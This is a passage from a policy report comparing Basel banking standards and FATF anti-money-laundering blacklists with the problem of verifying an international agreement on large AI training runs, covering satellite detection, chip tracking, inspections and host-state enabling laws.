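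A precise and demanding standard emerges only when both the major powers and the regulators agree. This happened in 2014, when the Basel Committee sharply raised the capital that banks must hold against securitised loans. But the EU and the UK soon wanted to revive their securitisation markets, and an official of the European Central Bank compared the new rules to pricing flood insurance in Madrid by what had happened in New Orleans. In 2018 the Committee lowered the requirements for simpler products.

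James and Quaglia chose one case for each of their four outcomes, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. But the trading rules since 2023 seem to have followed the same course as the securitisation rules. Regulators agreed on a demanding standard, the United States moved away from it, and others began to weaken their own versions. If the Committee now revises the standard to match these weaker versions, compliance will improve without any bank holding more capital.

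### What the assessors could see

The team that assessed the EU's rules could read the law, find missing or weaker provisions, and estimate their effect, as it did with the small-business discount. But it could not say whether the rules worked. According to the Basel Committee, the team did not judge whether EU banks had enough capital, assess how well supervisors did their job, or verify what banks actually did.

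Even the team's estimates relied on data it accepted in good faith. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, supplied the figures as totals so that nobody could identify individual banks, and the team checked only that the calculations seemed reasonable. Because the sample contained only one or two banks from most countries, the team usually could not tell where in the EU a weak rule mattered most. On some questions, it relied entirely on what governments told it. For example, EU law allowed states to waive a minimum level of capital for banks that used their own models, and the nine governments confirmed that they had not done so for any bank in the sample.

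In one case, the assessors did look beyond the law to what banks were telling investors. Under Basel III, a bank's best capital should be money that investors cannot withdraw and that absorbs losses. The assessors found that some banks in one cooperative group told investors they could redeem their shares and would not bear losses if the bank failed. The assessors recorded this as a departure from the standard but left it out of the grade, partly because the standard was vague about how much freedom cooperatives should have.

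Other methods can reveal more. In 2013 the Committee compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers and found that differences between their models could move a bank's reported ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. The IMF and the World Bank also review the quality of supervision through interviews and visits. But to find the $2 million of bad loans in the example bank, someone has to check in the loan files whether the borrowers are still paying. The national supervisor has the legal power to do that, but it may have chosen not to.

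## How did blacklists get money-laundering laws passed?

A bad grade from the Basel Committee carries no penalty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, also works without a treaty and cannot fine anyone. But it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and a listed country can lose foreign money. FATF (2022) reports that by April 2022 the organization had publicly named more than 80 jurisdictions under its current procedure, and more than 60 of them had made the required changes and left the lists.

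### Standards that call for particular laws

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that criminals can spend them openly. The G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, set up the FATF in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. The FATF has 38 member jurisdictions and two regional members, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Nine regional bodies apply the FATF's standards to their own members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow those standards.

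The FATF's 40 Recommendations are soft law, but they are clear about what a government must legislate. It must make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, create a legal way to freeze terrorists' assets, and require banks to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The FATF treats the six Recommendations containing these duties as essential for every country. The rules on terrorist financing came after the attacks of September 2001. Al-Jarani, in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win*, notes that they borrowed heavily from laws written against drug cartels.

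### The first list, 2000 to 2006

In June 2000 the FATF named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", among them Russia, Israel, the Philippines, Panama and the Cayman Islands. None was a member at the time. The FATF added eight more in 2001. Members told their banks to take special care with business from the listed places, and the FATF threatened countermeasures against any listed place that did nothing.

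Some blacklisted governments acted quickly. The FATF gave the Philippines until 30 September 2001 to pass a law, and its president signed one on 29 September. Russia passed its law in August 2001, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed hundreds of banks with no real presence there, was slower, and the FATF called for countermeasures against it in December 2001. Myanmar was the last to leave the list, in October 2006.

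Critics objected that a small group of mostly rich countries was judging outsiders by criteria it had written. The FATF added no names after 2001 and later built a new system based on evaluations of both members and non-members.

### From evaluation to blacklist

In a mutual evaluation, experts from several governments study a country's laws, visit it and publish two sets of ratings. The first set has 40 ratings for technical compliance, one for each Recommendation, on a scale of "compliant", "largely compliant", "partially compliant" and "non-compliant". The second has 11 ratings for effectiveness, which covers such things as whether prosecutors convict launderers and whether criminals lose their money. These are high, substantial, moderate or low. A country with a perfect statute and no convictions could be rated "compliant" for its law and "low" for its prosecutions.

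Every country then reports back on its progress, and those with weaker results go into "enhanced follow-up", which means more frequent reports. The worst results lead to a referral, in which a review group decides whether the country belongs on a list. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, any one of these results was enough:

- 20 or more of the 40 technical ratings below "largely compliant"
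- three or more of the six essential Recommendations below "largely compliant"
- nine or more of the 11 outcomes rated moderate or low, with at least two of them low
- six or more outcomes rated low

The FATF could also review a country that refused to join a regional body, did not allow its evaluation to be published on time, or was nominated by a member because of a particular risk.

A country that has serious gaps and agrees to fix them goes on the FATF's grey list, formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", with an action plan and deadlines. Côte d'Ivoire went on the list in October 2024 with a plan that covered bank supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. In June 2026 the FATF found the plan substantially complete and sent a team to check that the reforms were real and would last. It removed the country on 30 October, according to allAfrica's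 *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

The black list is for the most serious cases. The FATF asks all countries to make their banks apply extra checks to business with a blacklisted state. In the worst cases, it also asks countries to take countermeasures, such as barring that state's banks from opening branches. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on the list after the October 2026 meeting, but only Iran and North Korea faced countermeasures (National Law Review, *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*, 2026). The FATF will consider countermeasures against Myanmar if it sees no further progress there by February 2027.

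The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, which leaves 18.

A new round of evaluations, which gives more weight to results, is under way. Canada's report came out in September 2026. Some experts had thought that recent penalties against large Canadian banks might lead to grey-listing, but Canada got six substantial ratings, five moderate and none low, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026).

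### Why banks did most of the work

A bank in Abidjan that wants to pay a supplier in dollars usually needs an account with a larger bank, called a correspondent, that can move dollars through New York. The correspondent's own regulators can penalize it if dirty money passes through that account. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion after it handled more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting it in time, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

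Suppose, with invented figures, that a correspondent bank earns $100,000 a year from the Abidjan account and sees a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $50 million fine. The expected cost of the fine is $5,000 a year, so the account is worth keeping. If the FATF then lists the country, the bank raises its estimate of the chance of a fine to 1 in 1,000, which brings the expected cost to $50,000, and spends another $60,000 a year on checks. The account now loses $10,000 a year, and the bank can raise its fees or close the account without anyone's permission.

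Once the FATF's members agree to list a country such as Côte d'Ivoire, each bank decides for itself how to respond. Foreign governments don't need a vote in parliament or have to explain sanctions to an ally. In the United States, grey-listing does not by itself oblige a bank to apply extra checks to every customer linked to the country, and a bank that does so anyway is protecting itself.

Some countries have also tied their law to the list. British banks and other regulated firms must make extra checks on customers based in a blacklisted country. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that they must use the names on the FATF's website, which can change three times a year. Parliament voted for the rule once and does not vote on each country. Until 30 June 2026, the duty also covered countries on the grey list. Ending that requirement will show whether banks stay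 as cautious about those countries when the law no longer makes them.

### Did listing cause the laws?

The political scientist Julia Morse named this mechanism market enforcement. She argues that it works when banks and investors trust the FATF's judgement and the listed country has to compete for capital. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she examined whether states had made terrorist financing a crime and concluded that listing pushed governments to comply.

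It is harder to show that the banks were the reason these laws passed. A listed government also hears from the IMF, aid donors and the US Treasury, gets offers of technical help, and receives press coverage. Any of these might get a bill through parliament. The conference draft *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports results that cast doubt on the market explanation and says that earlier studies did too.

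If markets do punish listed countries, less money should flow into them. Kida and Paetzold tested this in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They used a machine-learning method to choose which of many country characteristics to control for, because a country with weak money-laundering controls may also have a banking crisis or a corrupt government, and investors would avoid it anyway. They found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows, averaging 7.6% of GDP.

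*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a later study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect. It used a similar method on bank transactions and capital flows, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compared inflows just before and just after the FATF announced each listing, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Little else about a country should change in those few days, so this is good evidence that the listing caused the drop.

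The second design probably estimates the announcement's effect more reliably, but it could miss part of the total, because a country's evaluation is public long before the listing and investors may already have left. Even the smaller figure would worry a finance minister. But neither study of capital flows tested whether the lost money led to new laws, so the claim that banks got the laws passed still rests mostly on Morse's work and on the timing in cases like the Philippines.

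### More laws than results

In April 2022 the FATF reviewed the 120 jurisdictions it and its partners had evaluated since 2013. It judged that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the 40 Recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. That is an impressive result in ten years for a soft-law standard, but the effectiveness ratings were far worse.

| Group | Technical ratings "compliant" or "largely compliant" | Effectiveness ratings "high" or "substantial" |
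|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

The gap was especially wide for company ownership. Criminals often hide money in shell companies, which have no real business, so the FATF wants officials to be able to find the "beneficial owner", the person who really owns or controls a company. About half the countries (52%) had adequate laws on this, but only 9% were getting good results. Only 10% supervised banks and other firms effectively.

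Part of the gap comes from the way the FATF counted. When a country fixed a law after its evaluation, the FATF raised its technical rating but left its effectiveness ratings unchanged. A country that passed a good law in 2018 and enforced it well from 2020 would count as having the law but no results. Part of the gap also comes from the time new laws take to work.

But many governments were clearly trying to do well in the evaluation. Each country is supposed to study its own laundering risks and base its policies on what it finds. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest study within a year of the assessors' visit, leaving little time to act on it. The FATF itself complains of a "tick box" approach. This resembles the mock compliance that Walter found in Asian banking, though some of these governments may have lacked investigators and trained judges.

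A training agreement that graded its parties on their statutes could prompt a similar rush to pass them. Assessors would have to visit the national authority and look at its files, as FATF teams do when they rate effectiveness, to find out whether anyone reads the declarations.

### Poor countries and political choices

Countries with the least capacity do worst. The FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of the effectiveness ratings in the world's least developed countries were low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* (2026). Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are on the grey list, and none has many officials to spare for an action plan. If banks react to a listing by cutting trade credit, exporters who never laundered money lose business. The FATF says extra checks should not block aid or the money migrants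 send home. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that the FATF also agreed in October to tailor its assessments to low-capacity countries and focus on the most important reforms.

The criteria for referral also leave much room for choice. Members of the regional bodies did well on only 14% of the 11 outcomes, or about 1.5 each. The typical member was therefore close to the threshold of nine poor ratings, yet far fewer countries were on the lists at any one time than this would suggest. The FATF chose partly by size, giving priority to countries with a money supply above $5 billion. It also considers how much a country has fixed since its evaluation, so a list of 18 doesn't necessarily reflect favouritism.

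Russia is the usual example of politics influencing which countries are listed. The FATF suspended its membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine (FATF, 2026). Ukraine has repeatedly asked for Russia to be blacklisted, but Russia is on neither list. Membership does not always protect a country from being listed, since the FATF has grey-listed Türkiye and South Africa, both members. It has never listed a country as central to world finance as the United States.

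### American company ownership

The FATF gave the United States its lowest technical rating in 2016 for Recommendation 24, which covers who owns companies, and a low rating for effectiveness in the same area. A person could set up a company in many American states without telling any official who owned it.

Congress responded in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to report their real owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024. That year the FATF raised the technical rating from non-compliant to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024).

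The improvement lasted about a year. The new Trump administration exempted all American companies in March 2025, after court rulings had made the reporting deadline uncertain, according to Mondaq's *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed* (2026). FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report, but they may leave out any owner who is American. Domestic companies had already filed about 15 million reports, and FinCEN plans to delete the information it holds on Americans. It cites privacy, information security and public trust, and many commenters on the rule had asked for deletion.

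The FATF published its new evaluation on 1 December 2026. It called the American system "mature and highly capable" and gave it good ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes and 30 of the 40 Recommendations. American courts convicted 6,441 people of money laundering between 2021 and 2025. But *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the country still rated low for effectiveness on company ownership, and that its rating on Recommendation 24 had fallen to partially compliant. The original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, but the current one covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. The FATF had also tightened Recommendation 24 in 2022, which may partly explain the lower rating on it.

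Over ten years, the technical rating rose two grades and fell one, while the rating for results did not change. The United States had a law that satisfied foreign assessors, but the government withdrew most of it before it had been in force long enough to show results.

The government did this without repealing the act. Congress had let the Treasury grant exemptions, and the Treasury exempted nearly everyone. An enabling law for an AI agreement would have the same weakness if it let ministers adjust the compute threshold by regulation, because a later minister could raise the threshold until no company had to declare anything. Foreign assessors who checked only whether the statute was still in force would miss the change.

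The FATF did not grey-list the United States but put it in enhanced follow-up, with three years to complete a list of reforms that includes ending the exemption for Americans. The United States was far from meeting the previous round's criteria for referral, with only two outcomes rated low and no more than ten poor technical ratings. Any country with the same ratings would also have avoided referral. But the criteria count weaknesses without weighing the damage each does abroad, and secret companies in the world's largest economy are useful to criminals everywhere.

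Grey-listing might not have worked on the United States. A correspondent bank loses little by dropping a customer in Abidjan, but it would lose its own access to dollars if it dropped its American partners.

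## What can be verified in a state that has not passed the laws?

Blacklists work slowly, if at all, so some parties to the agreement would probably spend years without the laws to carry it out. The other parties would still want to know whether companies in those states were training large models without declaring them. How much they could find out depends on whose permission each method of checking needs.

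Researchers usually classify verification methods by criteria other than the laws they require. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* comes closest to a legal classification. It distinguishes national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence), methods that need the suspected state's approval, and methods that need rules on advanced hardware. Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, but these categories don't specify who has to agree. Oversight, for example, includes both audits that a company invites and audits that a statute forces it to accept.

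The table sorts the main methods by the legal authority they need in the host state.

| Authority needed in the host state | Methods | What they can show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite and infrared images, public power data, trade and company records, intelligence | Where large sites are, roughly how big they are, who bought chips | In use |
| Another state's law | Chip suppliers' records, remote checks of a chip's location | How many chips a buyer received and whether they are still there | Records exist; location checks could start in about a year |
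| Consent, but no statute | Visits to government sites, flights overhead, contracts, embedded evaluators | Potentially everything, but only where the owner agrees | Visits could start at once; two companies have promised evaluators |
| Host law | Compelled declarations, inspection of unwilling firms, protected interviews, workload monitoring | Whether declarations are true and what known chips computed | Inspections and interviews are well established; most monitoring technology needs years of research |

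*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that companies' declarations are true and checking that they are complete. An undeclared training run could take place in a hidden data centre or a known one. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding a large hidden data centre, but they can learn very little about what a known one is computing.

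### Images, records and intelligence

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide at a large site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this equipment becomes less noticeable as sites get smaller. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have even one cooling tower, so rows of them beside a small building look unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

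In one test of satellite images, a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that the figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Infrared images can also show that a building is giving off heat, so its machines are probably running. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them.

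These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to other methods, because a state could build underground or underwater. But few companies have built data centres underwater, and hiring one would mean that more people knew about the site.

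Power data can help confirm a suspected data centre. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Outsiders can see new power lines and substations, and sometimes read about them in planning documents. Meter readings would reveal more, but only the utility has them. If the state owns the grid, the government can ask for the readings, whereas a private utility might refuse unless a law required it to share them. Even good readings can mislead, since cryptocurrency mines have the same steady load. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, the largest drawing up to 500 megawatts.

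Trade and company records show who owns the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also used permits, company documents and satellite images to find where the chips are, but it located sites holding only 15% of them, though it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is very high, because a million chips that each matched an H100 could together perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in about three days.

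Intelligence is the only method in this group that might reveal what a known data centre is computing. An agency might recruit an engineer, intercept messages or break into a network, and Baker and colleagues note that these methods can work without the other state's cooperation. Nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national agencies. But third countries find intelligence hard to check, and most states have little of their own. In an agreement that included the United States and China, smaller parties might have to trust those two to watch each other out of self-interest.

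### Why a visible building isn't enough

Suppose a satellite photographs a new data centre and trade records show that it holds 50,000 H100s. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to complete a training run if the chips work at 40% of their peak rate, a little slower than in the earlier examples.

| H100s | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
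| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 70 hours | almost 10 months |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |

The MIRI draft allows up to 16 unmonitored H100s, which would need about five years to reach its ban on training at $10^{24}$ FLOP. The 50,000 in the photograph would need about 14 hours. The building would look the same from above whether they spent a week completing twelve forbidden runs or processing customers' questions.

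If satellite images show no large data centre in a state, the other parties can be fairly confident that no training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP took place there in the past six months, whatever laws the state has passed. A company would need about 16,000 H100s to complete such a run in six months, and satellites can reliably detect sites with 10,000 or more. Most countries probably have no data centre that large today.

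That confidence would weaken if a company could spread one run over several smaller sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as a precaution, that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency, so monitors will have to cover small data centres too. Even without splitting, the limit in the MIRI draft is much harder to check from above, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s can exceed it in three days and a cluster of 1,000 can exceed it in a month.

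### Following the chips from abroad

A state without the laws may have no chip register, but the companies that sold it the chips have sales records. Few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the states where these companies are based require them to keep and share records, as some export controls already do, other governments can estimate how many chips entered a country without asking anyone there.

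The buyer may later resell or move the chips, so someone also has to check where they are. Servers at known places could do this by sending each chip a message and timing its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Timings from several servers narrow down its position. The owner doesn't have to reveal the exact address or what the chip is doing.

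Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine answer from the approved location while the real chip works elsewhere. They think chips probably need better security before governments can rely on this method. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, are more optimistic about export controls. They examine ways to check where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. These checks could be in place within about a year, run by the US Commerce Department's export office, exporters or accredited auditors, and they say the same checks could help to monitor a future AI agreement. The two papers may differ partly because Scher and Thiergart want a method that can withstand a well-funded government,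 which is harder than stopping an ordinary smuggler.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain and a training run spread over many buildings has no single site to find. Tracking works best for chips that have not been made yet, since millions are already in use and some have changed hands several times. It would also miss chips from a supplier whose government stayed outside the agreement. Even a perfect record of every chip would only measure computing capacity more accurately than satellites can, and inspectors would still need another way to learn what the chips had computed.

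### What consent can open

A government needs no new law to show inspectors a cluster it owns, just as the United States needed none to open its military chemical sites in 1997. A party without the laws could also open its national laboratories to inspectors, let foreign aircraft photograph a suspicious building, and tell a state-owned utility to release its meter readings.

Companies can agree to inspection too. A chip seller's contract could require buyers to admit inspectors or lose their supply of new chips or their technical support. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with permission to enter could immediately start counting the chips and using cameras to make sure that none leave the building. They stress that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

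The most ambitious offer of access so far came from the leading American laboratories. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development and proposing, among other things, to place independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

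In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that an embedded evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model is being developed, including continuing access to the systems that train it. The evaluator would test whether the model had reached agreed danger thresholds, and would almost certainly notice a run that occupied tens of thousands of chips for two months. At companies that take part, embedded evaluators could reveal more about training than satellites could.

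However, embedded evaluators would leave gaps in verifying a treaty. Like the outside evaluators that Illinois requires, they would judge safety, not look for undeclared runs. They would need the company's permission to report a run to an international secretariat, and the company could refuse or withdraw it. An evaluator at one laboratory would also know nothing about a rival that had promised no access, or about a cloud provider that rented chips to someone else.

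Voluntary access also tends to come from companies with little to hide. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, other states may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The inference is weaker where no law requires cooperation. A company that turns inspectors away may be hiding a training run, or its lawyers may have told it that it has no duty to expose its trade secrets.

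### What only host law can compel

Most methods that reveal what a chip has computed start with a declaration. An inspector who finds 50,000 chips in a state without compulsory declarations has no official account to check them against. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that companies' own reports do not replace outside oversight, but outside oversight is much harder without them. Even the modest US-China incident channel has this problem. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents.

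The law must also give inspectors access when an owner refuses it and protect the people they interview. Large training projects employ many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose showing employees some of their company's declarations in confidence and having them meet inspectors regularly, so that a meeting doesn't suggest that someone is an informer. Interviews could also expose inconsistencies between the accounts of people trying to hide a violation.

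A foreign secretariat could open a telephone line for whistleblowers without the host state's help, but it could not arrange those regular meetings or stop an employer from suing someone who called. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work. A government could restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen people. AI systems may also take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who know enough to report anything.

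Monitoring the computation would provide the most direct evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, of which three are technical layers for this monitoring and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

In the on-chip layer, each AI chip keeps a signed record of the code and data it used. This would be the most precise method, but a government that controls the building housing the chips has years to attack them. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD chips. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

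Network taps are separate devices that record samples of the data passing between chips. Training a model produces different traffic from answering questions with it, so inspectors could check whether the samples fit the work the company declared. The strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to check a cluster's traffic when the two sides have no processor that both trust.

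Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, and inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing took place. In a hypothetical example, the 50,000 H100s run for 30 days at 40% of their peak rate and perform about $5.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The company declares $2 \times 10^{25}$ for training and the same amount for serving customers. Inspectors then ask about the remaining $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. To check the declared training, they can pick a random stretch of the run, rerun it on computers they trust, and see whether the rerun produces roughly the same weights.

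A company could hide a training run within the estimate's margin of error. If the readings were accurate to within 10%, the uncertainty would be about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, enough for five runs that the MIRI draft forbids. Under a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the same error would matter much less.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to avoid some of this accounting. Inspectors could limit how much data flows in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, so that the groups could still answer users' questions but many groups could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the company's code.

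Most of these tools are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation introduced today, but could after five years of serious effort. In one scheme they describe, data centres would contain special verification hardware, and a separate data centre trusted by both sides would analyse the results without leaking secrets. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they expect most other methods to take years of research. Baker and colleagues say determined states could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until there is much more progress. Amodo, a group that builds such tools, still asks companies and governments which claims they most want to check in its newsletter *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

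Companies would have good reasons to refuse these devices if they could. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the War on the Rocks article that supplied the reference agreement, warns that even simple totals, collected over time, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or which sites do military work. Daley wants monitors to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected side check what the monitors have kept. A company might accept such safeguards if a statute required the monitoring and punished leaks. It would be less likely to volunteer for monitoring that its competitors could avoid.

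The missing laws matter more because the technology is immature. Inspectors with a right of entry can partly make up for missing sensors by visiting more often, questioning engineers and examining logs. Without that right, they lack access as well as sensors, and better sensors won't help until someone has the power to install them.

### How much do several weak methods add up to?

A state that relies on several imperfect methods may still have a good chance of noticing a violation. Suppose, with invented figures, that satellite images have a 0.3 chance of exposing an undeclared run, chip and trade records also have a 0.3 chance, and intelligence has a 0.2 chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes the run is

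$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8) = 0.61$$

or 61%. The host state then passes its enabling law, which adds inspections and protected whistleblowers, each with a 0.6 chance. The chance of exposure becomes

$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.4) = 0.94$$

or 94%. With the law, the chance that the run escapes notice falls from 39% to 6%.

Methods are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the others will fail. Real methods are unlikely to be independent, because a government careful enough to put a data centre underground will probably also buy its chips through front companies and watch its staff. Suppose half of all violators are careful, and each of the three outside methods has only a 0.05 chance of exposing them. The other half are careless, and the chances of exposing them are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35. The averages are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, but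 the overall chance of exposure drops from 61% to 51%, and for a careful violator it is only 14%.

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but they also see a connection that helps inspectors: each extra step taken to defeat one method, such as altering a chip or hiring a specialist builder, involves more people who might talk. But if the government is behind the training run, it can mislead inspectors, intimidate engineers and falsify records at the same time, so a single cause would weaken both 0.6 layers.

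In a state without the enabling law, a company may be less likely to be caught if it trains at a large, well-known commercial site than if it hides the run. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational violator will look for the route with the lowest chance of detection. The figures for satellites and trade records assume a hidden data centre. At a well-known site, those two methods reveal nothing new, which leaves only the 20% chance of detection through intelligence. With the enabling law, the chance of detection there would be 87%.

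Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the five methods wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, about 23% of innocent sites will be flagged by at least one. A state with the necessary laws can clear a company by examining its logs, but in a state without them, the suspicion may last until the company chooses to prove its innocence.

The timing of the discovery matters too. Daley argues that if the other side learns of a run only after the company has trained and copied the model, it has gained information but no warning. Satellites give fairly good warning of new construction, because they can spot a large building months before anyone installs the chips. They give no warning of a new run in an existing building, where 50,000 H100s could reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in 58 days.

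### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, thinks limits on AI cannot be checked at all. Discussing proposals to slow frontier development on Fox News in September 2026, he contrasted AI with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union and said of China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He argued that the United States would let China win the contest if it held back its own companies.

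Sacks has a strong case that states cannot verify what Chinese data centres are computing today. Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about verification in general, also judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation. If a treaty capping the size of training runs took effect this winter, verifying it would depend heavily on intelligence and on whatever access Beijing chose to give.

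But he overstates this if he means that the United States can verify nothing now or never will be able to. American agencies can already look for large new data centres and track much of the chip trade. An agreement to give warning of large training runs also needs less certainty than a cap, because each side can keep developing its own models and loses less if the other cheats.

The Soviet comparison supports Sacks less than it seems to. Governments began negotiating before they could reliably verify every kind of nuclear weapon or test, and in 1963 they left underground tests out of the treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that negotiators managed in the nuclear case. That preparation includes developing affordable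 ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete early system with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments have the political will.

In China, a missing statute may matter less than whether the government will let foreigners in. The legal gap is more serious in the United States, which has no federal law on frontier AI, so Beijing could make Sacks's objection in reverse. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that safety rules worked on its own companies.

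## Can other states' laws reach training done there?

A government without the necessary laws has little control over a company that trains on its territory, but another government may have more. The company may have a parent in a state that has passed all the necessary laws, rent its machines from an American cloud provider, or use chips that need an American licence. Foreign lawmakers can regulate any of these links.

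### When would a company train abroad?

A company can move a training run abroad without moving its engineers, who control the cluster over a network. The training text for a large model might fill 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit link carries in about 13 hours. The same link can send back a finished model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, in under half an hour. The company does need a building abroad with thousands of closely linked chips, reliable power, and enough security to stop anyone from copying the weights, and few buildings have all three.

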